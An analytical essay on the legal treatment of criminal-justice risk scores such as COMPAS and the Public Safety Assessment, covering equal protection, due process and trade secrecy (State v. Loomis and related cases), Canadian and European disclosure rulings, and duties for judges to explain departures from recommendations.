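American courts treat intentional and unintentional disparities very differently. If an official deliberately treats people differently because of race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few policies survive. This would probably also condemn a judge who released group A's defendants because of their race, however good the motive. If a neutral practice merely falls harder on one race, the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Constitution forbids it only when a discriminatory purpose lies behind it. Age gets much weaker protection. Courts accept different treatment by age if it has any rational basis, so Virginia's leniency toward the young is safe. (Eric Loomis's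 complaint that COMPAS counted his sex against him relied on due process instead.)

Proving discriminatory purpose from statistics is extremely difficult in a criminal case. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), Warren McCleskey, a Black man on death row in Georgia, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. It found that killing a white victim multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3, after allowing for dozens of other factors. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against him, five votes to four. He had to show that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, the majority demanded "exceptionally clear proof".

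A Black defendant in Kentucky who got money bail despite a low score would be in a worse position. Albright's figures cover hundreds of judges, and most of the gap may have arisen without any judge treating defendants differently by race. Virginia's pattern looks more like discrimination as courts understand it, but an average over many judges doesn't show what any one judge did. The judge can usually also cite a lawful reason, such as "flight risk".

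The judge's own record would be better evidence, but it usually includes too few cases. Suppose a judge has dealt with 50 Black and 50 white low-risk defendants, and the white defendants avoided money bail 8 percentage points more often. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. Clearly distinguishing an 8-point gap from chance would take roughly 300 defendants of each race.

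Challenging a whole system is sometimes easier. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order against the cash bail system of Harris County, Texas. But that case concerned people jailed because they were poor, so the unequal treatment was built into the policy itself. In 2023, the full Fifth Circuit also held in a similar case from Dallas that such challenges belong in state courts.

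Other laws let individuals rely more on statistical patterns. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge a sentence without proving intent, including by showing that courts in the county have more often given longer sentences to people of their race for the same offense. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), a case about Roma schoolchildren, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that statistics can create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the state must then rebut, so McCleskey's problem is partly specific to American law.

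### Monitoring deviations by group

A single defendant can rarely prove a pattern of unequal treatment, so courts could monitor judges' deviations for such patterns themselves. But judges might then stop deviating so that their statistics don't look biased, and monitoring meant to make their use of discretion fairer would reduce that discretion in practice.

The Kentucky and Virginia studies suggest that this risk is avoidable, because neither needed to name a judge. Most of Kentucky's disparity was visible only in statewide figures, so checking judges one at a time would have missed it. Virginia's was mostly within courtrooms, but Stevenson and Doleac found it by pooling many judges' cases. A court system could publish pooled results and give judges their own figures privately, with the margin of error. (Some countries restrict publishing statistics about named judges anyway.) The private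 figures would be informative only for judges who decide many cases. In Kentucky, 114 of the 433 judges made 97.5 percent of the decisions.

Monitors would also have to count lenient and harsh deviations separately, and track the overall rate of each as well as the racial gap. Kentucky's judges could have closed the gap without helping anyone, by setting money bail for more white defendants.

Pooled figures can't get a jailed defendant released, but a legislature could use them to find counties where its recommendation isn't taking effect, a problem that disciplining individual judges wouldn't solve. Deciding which gaps to treat as problems is harder. A monitor that flagged every difference between groups in Virginia would have flagged leniency toward young defendants first, because that was the largest difference, and judges who responded by following the tool would have sent more teenagers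 to prison.

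## Due process and the right to contest a recommendation

A defendant who can't prove that courts treat a whole group unfairly may still be able to show that one score is wrong. To do that, the defendant needs to know which facts went into the score and how much each one counted. Sam can look up both for the Public Safety Assessment. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after reading his COMPAS scores. Loomis could check the facts used in those scores, but not how much each one counted. His appeal became the leading American case on whether a court may use a score whose method is secret.

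### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but Loomis said he drove it only afterward. He faced five charges and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious ones: attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

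The background report for Loomis's sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which were high for all three risks: misconduct before trial, new crimes in general and new violent crimes. The report also carried a warning from the state's corrections department against using risk scores to decide how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as sentencing factors. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

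Loomis made three due process claims on appeal. One was that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he could not check a score's accuracy without knowing how Northpointe calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that his report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. It said he could correct any mistakes in the answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading. He and Horne also had the same copy of the assessment.

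Loomis also claimed a right to an individualized sentence. COMPAS compares a person with a group, much as car insurers do. The corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision would score medium or high for risk of violence even if they had never committed a violent offense. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score might violate due process, but it thought a score considered alongside other facts gave the judge a fuller picture of the individual.

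Finally, Loomis objected that the scores took his sex into account. The two sides disagreed about how, because the method was secret. Loomis thought COMPAS treated being male as a cause of crime, while the state thought it assessed everyone in the same way and then compared men with other men. The court held that either use was acceptable if it made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women and scores that left this out would misstate the risk for both sexes. It also found that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his sex in choosing the sentence.

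All seven justices voted to uphold the sentence in July 2016, but they put conditions on future use. A judge may consider COMPAS when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community, and what the terms of supervision should be. A judge may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every background report with a COMPAS score has to list these limits and warn the judge that:

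- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study of how well it works in Wisconsin;
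- its developers intended it for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

These rules are hard to apply together, because diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether that person goes to prison, which the score is not supposed to determine. Loomis's own case does not fit a reading in which scores may keep people out of prison but not put them there, because his high score counted against probation and the alternative was prison. The court answered that Horne had given the score "little or no weight". Horne had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it.

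Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, because relying on something means depending on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also thought the court did not understand COMPAS. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," yet the majority had refused, without giving a reason, to let Northpointe file a brief.

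### Malenchik v. State

The justices in Wisconsin drew on the Indiana Supreme Court's decision in *Malenchik v. State* (2010). Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The trial judge sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended, and twice mentioned his high score on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). The LSI-R covers ten areas, including criminal record, work, family, companions and attitudes, and Malenchik's score of 41 put him in the high-risk category.

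All five justices of the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence. They held that a score is neither an aggravating factor, which could justify a longer sentence, nor a mitigating one. Judges could still use it to supplement other evidence when deciding whether to suspend a sentence or what treatment to order. According to its manual, the LSI-R was never designed to help set a just penalty.

The rule also kept defendants from benefiting from low scores. In *J.S. v. State* (2010), decided the same day, the Indiana Supreme Court applied it to a man convicted of child molesting who wanted credit for a relatively low score. Case Clips (2010), a digest of Indiana rulings, quotes the court's admission that such a score seems to overlap with two mitigating factors in the state's statute, both about how the offender is likely to behave.

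Malenchik also complained that his lawyer had not received the scoring sheets before the hearing. The court answered that a defendant sees the result in the background report and can challenge it. But parts of the LSI-R depend on a probation officer's opinion. On many questions, the officer chooses between answers such as "some room for improvement" and "a very clear and strong need for improvement". A lawyer who sees only a total, or even a breakdown by area, can't tell which of these answers to dispute.

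### The argument for tolerating secrecy

Both courts reasoned in roughly the same way:

1. The score only informs the sentence.
2. The judge is free to reject it.
3. Other facts, which the defendant can see and dispute, support the sentence without it.
4. So the sentence can be fair even if the defendant can't see how the tool or its user arrived at the score.

It is hard to establish even that a score only informed a sentence. The Indiana justices could not tell from the transcript what Malenchik's score had contributed to his sentence, because the court reporter had left out some punctuation. The trial judge may have said that the risk of reoffending was "quite high according to the LSIR", or may have said that it was quite high and then turned to what the tests suggested about treatment.

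A score that only informs a judge's decision can still change the outcome. Suppose a judge is undecided between probation and a year in prison, and a high score leads the judge to choose prison. The score was one of ten considerations, so most people wouldn't say the judge relied on it, but without it the defendant would have received probation. Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it doesn't remove this problem, because any factor worth considering must sometimes change the outcome.

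In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered undisclosed information that only partly influenced a sentence. A jury had recommended life imprisonment for Daniel Gardner, but the judge sentenced him to death after reading a background report with a confidential section that the defense never saw. The lead opinion concluded that Gardner was denied due process because the sentence was based "at least in part" on information he had no chance to deny or explain. Wisconsin's court of appeals extended this reasoning to lesser penalties in 1989.

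The Loomis court distinguished Gardner's case because Loomis had seen his scores. But a score gives a conclusion without the reasons for it. If a probation officer told a court that someone was high-risk and refused to say why, few lawyers would feel that they had a fair chance to respond. No officer can state exactly how much a client's bad attitude counted, as a defender of the ruling could point out. But a lawyer can at least ask the officer for reasons, and the officer isn't withholding a formula to protect a business.

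The other facts supporting Loomis's sentence don't show that the score had no effect on it. Loomis faced a maximum of seventeen and a half years, and his record and the seriousness of the crime could have supported a total of eight or fourteen years as easily as the eleven he received. Horne's assurance is some evidence that the score made no difference, although he gave it only after Loomis had attacked the sentence. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that there would have been no appeal if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. These facts make the result in Loomis's case easier to defend than the general rule. If the score didn't affect his sentence, its secrecy did him no harm, but that doesn't justify the rule for a defendant whose score did affect the sentence.

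### Green's objection

Green regards the courts' trust in judicial discretion as the central mistake. The more demanding policies on human oversight require a person to override bad outputs, understand how the tool works, and weigh its advice against other considerations. Green cites experiments suggesting that people do all three badly. They reject accurate predictions and accept inaccurate ones, and explanations can make them trust wrong answers more. In simulated cases, risk scores also led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other aims. People who react this way generally don't notice it.

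If Green is right, putting a judge in charge of a flawed tool makes it look safe without making it safer. Green argues that the Wisconsin court should have examined whether COMPAS was good enough to show to judges at all. The vendor, equivant, took the ruling as approval. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* was headlined "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", although the justices had written that they were in no position to assess the reliability of the research on COMPAS.

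The written warnings illustrate Green's complaint that the court gave judges conflicting guidance. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders still doesn't know by how much, or whether it has done so for the person in court. Taking two points off every Black defendant's score to correct for this would be crude and would probably violate equal protection.

The bail studies found that judges often deviated from the scores. Green accepts this but argues that the deviations usually do harm by increasing detention and racial disparities. Some harsh deviations, however, reflect disagreement with policy rather than a failure to spot an error. Green also acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's mistakes.

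The Wisconsin court let judges use scores for some decisions, such as whether to order drug testing or electronic monitoring, or how often someone must report to an officer. So Green also goes too far in arguing that the court wants judges to use scores only if the scores don't alter decisions, which would make them pointless. More generally, due process requires a fair procedure, but it doesn't require that judges never make mistakes.

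This answer supports relying on judges more than it supports keeping a score's workings secret. The staff in Allegheny County could check the scores against other information. A judge needs someone to point out what is wrong with a score, and nobody has a stronger motive to do so than the defendant. Yet neither Judge Horne nor the defendant, Loomis, could see COMPAS's weights. If using a score is fair because the judge is free to reject it, courts have reason to disclose more about the score.

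### Weighing the value of disclosure

American courts' standard test for how much procedure is due comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In that case, the US Supreme Court held that the government did not have to hold a hearing before it stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits. Courts weigh three things: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would help; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

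A sentencing court could decline to apply the *Mathews* test. In *Medina v. California* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the test is not the right framework for state rules of criminal procedure, where the Court gives more weight to tradition. But Wisconsin's court of appeals cited *Mathews* in 1989 when it ruled that judges can't simply refuse to show defendants their background reports. The table applies the test's three questions to a secret score at sentencing and an open one at a bail hearing.

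| | Secret score (COMPAS) | Open points table (PSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | Often years in prison | Days or months in jail before trial |
| Mistakes the defendant can find | Wrong facts in the listed answers | Wrong facts and wrong arithmetic |
| Mistakes likely to stay hidden | Faulty calculation, unsuitable weights or comparison group | Weights that don't suit the local population |
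| Most useful extra safeguard | Weights and test results, at least for a defense expert | The completed score sheet and time to read it |
| Government's interest in refusing | Keeping its contract with the company | A little staff and court time |

Suppose Loomis's report had wrongly listed twelve arrests instead of ten. He could have asked for a correction and a new score, but his lawyer would not have known whether removing two arrests would change it. If the score had stayed the same, nobody in the courtroom could have told whether arrests counted for little or the software had malfunctioned. Sam's lawyer can see how many points each fact added and check the total in a minute.

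The weights would also show how much of a score repeats what the judge already knows. Horne counted Loomis's history against him and then counted a score that Northpointe calculates largely from criminal history. The Indiana court saw nothing wrong with such duplication, because evidence at sentencing often overlaps. But a judge who can't tell how much a score overlaps with the other factors may treat it as independent confirmation of them, and Horne described COMPAS as reinforcing them.

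Openness about how a score is calculated does not guarantee a fair hearing. New York once classified people convicted of sex offenses by adding up points. In *Doe v. Pataki* (1998), a federal judge reproduced the entire transcript of one man's classification hearing, which cannot have lasted more than two minutes. The hearing court told him that he had 120 points and asked whether he contested any of that. He had no lawyer and no copy of the scoring instrument, and nobody explained how he had reached 120. The hearing put him in the category with the most public notification. A published table would help Sam as little if the lawyer first saw the score during a five-minute bail hearing.

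A court can follow a dispute over a score in detail when the parties have the scoring table. In *Love v. Bureau of Prisons* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out a prison scoring rule line by line. A prisoner gets three points for each earlier sentence of more than thirteen months, two for each shorter one of at least sixty days, and one for each other conviction, up to four. The judge could then identify differences between scoring rules. A judge could not do the same for COMPAS, because the parties do not have its scoring table.

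### Trade secrets

The government's interest in keeping COMPAS secret is mostly Northpointe's interest. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, which gives companies a reason to invest in better products. This protection also limits scrutiny outside criminal courts. *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia* (2022) presents a 14-month investigation by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, into automated decisions by the government of Washington, D.C. It reports that agencies and companies block audits because the companies claim that public scrutiny would damage their competitive position or have other harmful consequences.

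This interest would weigh more if secret tools were much better than open ones. In the studies described earlier, COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment had similarly modest accuracy. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. A state that buys a secret tool when a comparable open one is available chooses to make recommendations harder for defendants to contest.

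Courts can also let the defense examine a secret formula without making it public. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors and the maker of DNA-matching software to give a defense expert access to the software's source code under a confidentiality order. That case concerned trial evidence, which is subject to strict rules on scientific evidence, while in Wisconsin and Indiana the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

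A benefits case in Idaho involved a similar compromise. The state used a scoring tool to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and people whose budgets fell wanted the tool's manual in order to appeal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) records the state's position that its notice of the new budget contained everything due process required. The claimants' lawyers said they were not asking for every class member to get the manual without restriction.

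Under the Mathews test, then, the case for disclosing a secret score's weights to the defense is strong, at least when the score could affect whether someone goes to prison. Many scores contain no error worth disputing, so the likely benefit in any one case may be small. But confidential disclosure imposes little burden, and a year in prison is a serious loss of liberty.

### Canada's scoring matrix

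The Supreme Court of Canada considered a hidden scoring method in *May v. Ferndale Institution*, eleven years before Loomis. Five men serving life sentences in British Columbia challenged their transfers from minimum- to medium-security prisons. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Appeal Heard* (2005), prison officials told four of them that a computerized scale had given them a medium-security rating. The prisoners asked for the scoring matrix, which would show how the scale turned facts into a rating. The prison service replied that none was available.

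It was available, according to a summary of the judgment by the Canadian law firm Harper Grey. The majority held that withholding it was a clear breach of procedural fairness and of the prison service's statutory duty of disclosure. Three of the nine judges dissented, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgments in Appeals and Leave Applications* (2005). The court declared the transfers void and ordered the prison service to return the one man who was still in medium security because of them.

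These prisoners knew their ratings, just as Loomis knew his scores, but in Canada that was not enough. Some differences between the cases helped the prisoners. A Canadian statute required disclosure, no company claimed the matrix as a trade secret, and prison officials had made the decision, whereas Loomis had a public hearing before a judge. But Loomis had more to lose, since the Canadians were already serving life sentences and were disputing only their level of security.

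The right to see the matrix does not guarantee a better outcome. In *Mission Institution v. Khela* (2014), the prison service again failed to give a prisoner the scoring matrix, according to the Correctional Service of Canada's *Policy bulletin 451*. It also told him almost nothing about an anonymous informant. LawNow, a Canadian legal magazine, reports that the Supreme Court found his transfer unfair because the warden had disclosed too little. Officials later changed his classification, and he went back to maximum security after losing another appeal.

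### Who has to show that the tool works

Disclosing the weights lets a defendant check the arithmetic, but not whether the weights predict anything. Testing their predictions requires records of how hundreds or thousands of people behaved after release, which the state may have but a defendant almost never does.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada put this burden on the state. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected to five tools the prison service used to assess his risk of reoffending and potential for violence, because nobody had shown they were accurate for Indigenous people. Their results could affect his security level, parole and temporary absences, according to Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*. The court declared, by seven votes to two, that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps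 to keep accurate information about prisoners. It rejected his constitutional claims.

*Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), a plain-language summary by the Supreme Court of Canada's staff, says the ruling requires prison authorities to show that their psychological tests work for Indigenous prisoners. According to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018), this meant in practice that the prison service had to review the tests or stop using them.

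Wisconsin's court had faced a similar gap in the evidence. New York had found COMPAS satisfactory for its own population. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study then found that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own. The justices required a warning, which leaves the judge to guess how much the missing study matters. The Canadian approach is better suited to the problem because the prison service, unlike a sentencing judge, can commission a study. But that approach depended on a statute and did not give Ewert a new security rating.

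### An explanation the person can use

The European approach starts from what the affected person can understand. In February 2025, the CJEU decided case C-203/22, which built on its SCHUFA ruling about credit scores. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as insufficiently creditworthy, and she wanted to know why.

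The CJEU held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not, because she could not be expected to understand it. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then balances the two sides' rights. National law may not dictate that secrecy always prevails.

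Sam's points table already provides this kind of explanation, such as how much the pending charge raised the new-arrest score. This is more useful to a lawyer than a general account of the tool because it identifies the fact worth arguing about. But it also reveals something about the weights, and a company that explained every factor in a simple points table this way would reveal the whole table. Companies may therefore be unable to explain simple tools well while keeping their weights secret.

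The ruling's right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, so European defendants may not have it when a judge really decides the case. Criminal courts also mostly fall under a different EU law. Still, the CJEU's method for handling trade secrets would suit a sentencing hearing, where a judge is already present to examine the disputed material.

### American courts since 2016

The *Loomis* ruling soon drew criticism. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016), for example, argued that the court had failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. In 2018, the Iowa Supreme Court faced similar objections in *State v. Gordon* and *State v. Guise*, but did not decide the due process question because the defendants had not raised it at sentencing. *Loomis* therefore remains the main American authority on secret scores at sentencing, although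 it binds only Wisconsin's courts.

A defendant who must object at sentencing needs to know by then that an algorithm was used. Language models could make this a bigger problem. The defense receives the report that contains COMPAS scores, but a judge can ask a language model for a draft without either side knowing. Even a party who finds out can't request a points table, because a language model doesn't have one. Publishing the billions of numbers inside the model would explain less than the formula that the CJEU thought inadequate.

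Lawyers could test a draft by giving the model the same instructions and documents with one fact changed. But the answer may vary between runs even with the same facts, so a single different result would prove little. The lawyer would need many runs and access to the same version of the model, which is a lot to ask of a public defender with a full caseload. *Ewert* suggests that the institution adopting the tool should do this work. *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025) similarly argues that in American government, adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates procedural due process. An evaluation would show how often the model gets cases like a party's wrong, but not whether it got this one wrong, so the party would still need to see the draft.

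## Requiring judges to explain a deviation

Finding an error in a score helps a defendant only if the judge is willing to act on it. In some systems, a judge who departs from a recommendation must explain why, while a judge who follows it need not. Under such a rule, Sam's judge could order level 3 supervision without comment but would have to write down a reason for releasing Sam on a simple promise to return. Release would therefore take the judge more work, even though the law permits both decisions equally.

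### Which deviations the rule deters

A judge may reject a recommendation out of prejudice or on a hunch, and having to write down the reason makes both harder to hide. An appeal court also needs to know the reason to tell whether the deviation was justified. The people who maintain the tool can learn from the explanations too. If 40 judges in one year write that a "pending" charge had already been dropped, the county knows that its records are out of date. Requiring an explanation only when judges disagree with the tool also saves effort. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges would have had to explain their decisions in the 18 percent of bail cases where they deviated.

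The objection is that the requirement adds work only when a judge deviates. If a hearing lasts five minutes and an explanation takes three, deviating makes the case 60 percent longer. An election opponent can also quote the written explanation if the defendant reoffends, which adds to the blame that judges already risk by deviating. A judge who only slightly prefers to deviate will therefore often follow the recommendation instead.

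That might be a good thing, since a judge with only a slight preference may well be wrong, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse predictions when they deviated. Whether a duty to explain helps depends on which deviations it deters. Suppose a recommendation is unsuitable in 10 of 100 cases, and a judge with no duty to explain deviates in 20 cases, including eight of those 10. Suppose the duty then halves the number of deviations to 10.

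| | Good deviations | Bad deviations | Unsuitable recommendations followed | Total bad decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to explain | 8 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Duty deters only bad deviations | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Duty deters both kinds equally | 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Duty deters mostly good deviations | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The deviation rate is 10 percent in each of the last three rows, but the results range from excellent to worse than having no rule. The last row could happen because a careless judge can write "flight risk" in two seconds, while a careful one who has noticed something unusual in the file may need a paragraph to explain it.

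A court system could find out which row is most accurate by first introducing the duty in randomly chosen courthouses, without changing the tool or its recommendations anywhere. Researchers could then check whether the remaining deviations still correlate with facts that the tool omits, and measure how long the explanations take. None of the three systems below began with such a trial, so they provide only indirect evidence of the duty's effects.

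### Federal sentencing

The longest American experience with such a rule comes from the federal sentencing guidelines, a paper algorithm written by the US Sentencing Commission, an agency within the judicial branch. Since 1987, the guidelines have used a table of 43 offense levels and six criminal history categories to turn the facts of a case into a recommended range of months in prison.

The guidelines were mandatory until *United States v. Booker* (2005), and judges could depart from them only on limited grounds. A jury had found Freddie Booker guilty of possessing enough crack cocaine for a guideline sentence of up to 21 years and 10 months. The judge then found it more likely than not that he had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the bottom of the range to 30 years, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years. The Supreme Court held that this violated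 his right to a jury trial, because a binding rule had increased his sentence based on facts that no jury had found. The Court remedied this by making the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but they may sentence outside it.

Federal law requires a judge to state reasons in open court for every sentence, whether it falls inside or outside the guideline range. If the sentence is within a range that spans more than 24 months, the judge must also explain why it falls at that point in the range. If the sentence is outside the range, the judge must give a specific reason for the difference and repeat it in writing on a form called the statement of reasons, which goes to the Commission.

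In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court decided how strong that specific reason has to be. Brian Gall had joined an ecstasy ring as a college student and left it after about seven months. By the time prosecutors charged him, more than three years later, he had graduated and was working in construction. The guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation and explained why in detail. An appeals court overturned the sentence, reasoning that so large a deviation required extraordinary circumstances.

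The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that appeals courts must review sentences inside and outside the range under the same deferential standard. They may not demand extraordinary circumstances for a sentence outside the range, or use a formula that ties the required justification to the percentage deviation. But the Court thought it uncontroversial that a major departure needs "a more significant justification than a minor one", which is in some tension with the rest of the ruling. Earlier that year, in *Rita v. United States*, the Court had let appeals courts presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, and had said that a judge who simply applies the guidelines often needs to say little. Appeals courts may not presume that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable, but a judge who imposes one still has more to explain.

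Federal judges still deviate despite this duty. According to the Sentencing Commission, about 70 percent of sentences fell within the guideline range shortly before *Booker*, and in recent years fewer than half have. Prosecutors request many of the sentences below the range, often to reward cooperation, so judges' own deviations account for only part of the change. Judges already had to write specific reasons for departures before *Booker*. A 2003 law had also told appeals courts to examine departures afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge, and *Booker* ended both that requirement and the guidelines' binding force. Whether the guidelines bind and how strictly appeals courts review departures therefore seem to matter more than whether judges must give written reasons.

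The federal system is also the best place to see whether guidelines improve when judges explain their deviations. In *Rita*, the Supreme Court described a cycle in which judges give reasons and the Commission collects them and uses them to improve the guidelines. This works less well when the reasons are recorded on a form made up largely of checkboxes, because the Commission can't learn what was wrong with the range from a check beside "history and characteristics of the defendant". Disagreement with a policy is easier to learn from because it recurs. Many judges rejected guidelines that treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and in 2010 Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1. But the Commission had been criticizing the ratio since 1995, so the judges' reasons were at most one influence among several.

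Federal judges are unusually well placed to explain a deviation because they have life tenure, a background report that both sides have read, and often weeks to prepare. A bail judge who faces an election and a full courtroom has none of these advantages.

### New Jersey's bail law

New Jersey requires courts to explain departures from recommendations based on the Public Safety Assessment. The rule appears in the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021), under *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release*. If a court's order is "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" on how to release someone or on what conditions, the court must give an explanation in the document that authorizes the release.

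The wording covers deviations in both directions. The state's framework recommends regular phone calls and meetings for Sam, so a judge would have to explain either dropping them or adding an electronic ankle monitor. But the explanation belongs in a release document, which a judge who jails Sam until trial doesn't issue. Another section of the same law requires written findings and reasons in every detention order, whatever the tool recommended. New Jersey judges therefore have to explain release conditions only when they deviate from the recommendation, but have to give reasons for every detention.

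The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning court administration* (2014) requires judges to explain a deviation from the recommendation, but it doesn't specify how detailed the explanation has to be or what happens if the judge leaves it out. Judges also have little time to write it, because they must consider the assessment and recommendation and decide on release within 48 hours of the person's arrival in jail. A deviation is at least easy to see, because both lawyers receive the scores and recommendation before the first hearing and the judge reads them into the record, as Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019) report in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*.

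The New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) shows how an explanation helps on appeal. Police suspected Mercedes of shooting a man in the leg after a dispute on the road. When they arrested him a month later, they found 349 bags of heroin in the car. Two assessments, one for each set of charges, recommended against releasing him, but the trial judge refused to detain him.

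Because the judge had given reasons, the Supreme Court could examine them one at a time. It agreed that he had corrected a mistake in the score, because the drug assessment counted the shooting charges as pending at the time of the drug offense and they did not meet the definition. But it thought he was wrong to treat two earlier drug convictions as one because Mercedes was sentenced for both on the same day, to give little weight to nine missed court dates, and to discount the drug evidence because of doubts about an informant, which courts normally consider later. The court couldn't tell how much these points had affected the result, so it sent the case back. If the judge had written only "score inaccurate", the court could have confirmed the correction but would have missed the other problems.

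It is unknown whether New Jersey's rule discourages deviations. For *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (2021), Rengifo and colleagues observed a random sample of 372 hearings in two of the state's courts. Prosecutors asked to depart from the recommended level of monitoring in 16 percent of the hearings, and judges granted most of these requests, which increased supervision. In 39 percent of the hearings, the judge cut the review short, for example by not telling the defendant the scores or conditions. Older defendants and most Latino defendants were more likely to get this limited review. A rule that requires judges to explain only their deviations does not address hurried decisions to follow the tool.

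Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) studied 330 virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom. Deviations from the assessment were common, and most defendants ended up either in jail or under the strictest monitoring, including some whom the assessment rated as lower risk. Signs of danger, such as already being under monitoring or facing several charges, made deviations more likely. In that courtroom, having to explain deviations evidently didn't prevent harsh ones. This may be because harsh deviations are easy to explain, since a judge can cite four charges more readily than an impression that the defendant will come back.

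These studies have no comparison group of judges who could deviate without explaining. A before-and-after comparison wouldn't help much either, because New Jersey introduced the duty to explain in January 2017 along with the assessment and a new power to detain people without bail, and nearly ended money bail at the same time. Anderson and colleagues found only three cases in 2017 in which a judge set money bail as a first release condition.

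### What China's courts require

Many accounts of AI in Chinese courts describe a stricter rule, under which a judge who rejects the computer's advice must explain why in writing. The claim is usually traced to a 2022 report in the South China Morning Post, Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, which described software that recommends laws, drafts documents and corrects perceived errors in verdicts.

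Chen's report was based on a Chinese engineering paper by staff of the Supreme People's Court's information center and others. In that paper, *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe the same functions but mention no duty to consult AI or to explain rejecting it. Chen's report was also loose in other ways. It said that a judge's average workload fell by over a third, but the paper says only that judges' clerical desk work fell by more than 30 percent.

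The official policy, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), came out that December. It states that AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and that AI results are for reference only. Users may choose whether to use AI and may stop at any time. The Opinions do not require judges to explain why they reject AI output. According to the AI Justice Atlas, an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, so this guidance is the main text on the subject.

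The same Opinions, however, encourage courts to develop software that warns of deviations from the usual standards of judgment, which they list under court management, not under help for judges. CGTN (2022), a state broadcaster, described a system that compares a draft judgment with similar past cases and warns of inconsistencies, which "would require the judge to provide additional explanations". This is the closest official media come to the rule in the newspaper reports, but it concerns departures from earlier cases, not from AI advice in general.

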